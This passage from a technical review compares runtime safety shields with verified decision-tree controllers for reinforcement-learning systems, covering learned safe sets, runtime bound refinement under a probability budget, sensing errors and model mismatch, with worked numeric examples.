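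On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the network never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward of 1,000 for doing so. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the backup policy and its small invariant.

Hopper is also an example of why the method still needs a model. The backup policy and its invariant must exist before learning starts, and Goodall and Belardinelli derived Hopper's backup policy from the simulator's dynamics. On a real robot with unknown dynamics, engineers would have to obtain the backup policy and invariant another way.

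### Safe sets learned from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues learn the safe set itself in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. The designer supplies a list of functions of the state and action, and the method assumes that the probability of landing in any region is a weighted sum of them. It uses regression to estimate the effect of the unknown weights, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, then removes states that it can't show to be safe.

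From every state in the finished set, some sequence of decisions must keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer chooses ε and the required confidence η in this guarantee. An algorithm that searches through many candidate sets may find one that passes by luck, so certification requires fresh data, collected by a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on what the learner has done.

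Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of mountain car in which the car can leave the safe region. Each of two learning algorithms completed 9 of 30 training runs without a violation when unshielded, and all 30 with the shield. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with the shield for one algorithm. It fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast movements needed to climb the hill.

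The experiment does not establish a confidence level. The researchers set the uncertainty margin with a tuning parameter that is separate from η, and 30 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. They also describe the weighted-sum assumption as a compromise that does not literally describe physical systems. The method needs a grid over the state space, which had 6,000 points for mountain car's two variables and would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

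### Filling in the proof during operation

Feng and colleagues' method requires more knowledge of the environment in advance but provides a stronger guarantee. An expert proves safety once, and measurements then narrow the bounds on unknown quantities, such as brake strength in the earlier train example.

Because the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts this chance from a safety budget, typically about one in a million. Suppose the error in measuring a train's acceleration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an upper bound with a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the shield must add 0.56 to a single measurement but only 0.056 to the average of 100. A budget of 10⁻⁶ allows 100 such bounds. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the train remains protected.

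The learner could undermine these statistics by repeating a measurement until it got a favourable result. The shield therefore requires the learner to choose which measurements to combine without knowing their values, and uses each measurement in at most one control cycle.

The method can also handle quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a track. The expert must supply a limit on how much the slope's effect can change per metre. If this limit is 0.001 and the effect is at most 0.2 at one position, it is at most 0.25 at a position 50 metres away.

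Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of the system ever becoming unsafe is at most the budget. The expert's initial bounds already make the shield safe, so it needs data only to become less cautious. But the proof holds only if the real system obeys the expert's equations for some values of the unknowns. In one of their four case studies, a train learns to drive on a fixed circuit. The proof wouldn't apply if the equations treated the brakes' strength as constant but the brakes weakened as they heated up.

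*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) also describes shields that adapt during operation, but to newly discovered obstacles rather than unknown dynamics.

### From camera images to state variables

All these methods assume that the state is available as meaningful numbers. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong, for example, read positions and velocities instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues consider this a reasonable limitation for safety-critical systems, and they point out that most verification requires a model that uses such numbers. But on a real vehicle, another neural network may have to extract some of these numbers from camera images, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

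If the errors have a known limit, a proof can include them as it does a disturbance. Suppose the reading of the point's position can be wrong by up to 0.06. When the point is at 0.06, the tree may wrongly move it right, to 0.16. This is outside the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 but well inside the one from −0.3 to 0.3. The point stays within that larger interval for reading errors of up to 0.2.

A limit on sensing error is plausible for a simple position sensor but much harder to justify for a network that interprets images, because an unusual scene could make the network miss an obstacle altogether. The Gaussian-process shield assumes that the sensor noise has a known variance, and the method of Feng and colleagues requires a known noise distribution.

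Shields have the advantage of needing only the variables that matter for safety, while a tree needs every variable that matters for control. Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest shield did not need the screen image that the network used. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also work with a simplified state that omits everything irrelevant to safety. A robot that steers by camera could therefore keep its network and use a separate distance sensor for the shield, whereas a tree would need a perception system to supply all of its inputs.

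The few numbers the shield uses must still be accurate. If the point is at 0.45 and the sensor reads 0.35, the shield will allow a move to 0.55. Researchers have also built shields for visual input, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields based on learned representations generally lack guarantees for a finite amount of data.

### Does measuring the real state compensate for a wrong model?

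A proof made before deployment relies on the environment model's predictions for the whole run, while a shield starts each check from the state the system has actually reached. A shield might therefore cope better with a wrong model, since the model's errors have less time to build up.

Model errors can add up in proofs that follow a run step by step. If the point starts at 0 and moves right four times, a model with steps of 0.1 puts it at 0.4. With real steps of 0.12, it ends at 0.48, an error of 0.08. A shield that measures the position before every move only has to allow for the 0.02 error in the next move, however long the run lasts.

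The argument does not hold for proofs that use an inductive invariant. With these proofs, too, the tree reads the real state before every action, and the invariant only has to hold for one step at a time, so errors do not build up. The important factor is the margin the invariant leaves.

A permissive shield can leave less margin for model error than a tree. If the real steps were 0.12, the wider of the two earlier shields would fail, while the tree would still keep the point between −0.3 and 0.3. The shielded network can take any action that appears safe under the model, so it may operate where a small model error matters most.

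In systems with momentum, the shield also uses the model to decide when to intervene. Suppose the model of the earlier train overestimates how strong the brakes are, so the shield reserves 235 metres for braking when the train needs 500. Even with perfect measurements of the train's position, the shield will brake too late.

The experiments support this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields from single estimates. These shields read the true state at every step but still often missed the required safety level. The Gaussian-process shield also allowed violations until its model had enough data. Neither study included a verified tree or program, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches under the same wrong model.

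The stronger argument for shields is that they can change during operation. A shield can correct its model by comparing its predictions with what happens, and Feng and colleagues' method does this without a new proof. When the model changes, a tree deployed alone generally needs a new proof and possibly retraining. Zhu and colleagues similarly had to build a new guard for each changed system.

Learning during operation is safest when the shield starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as evidence arrives. If a train's shield starts with a model that overestimates braking force, the error may become apparent only when the train fails to stop.
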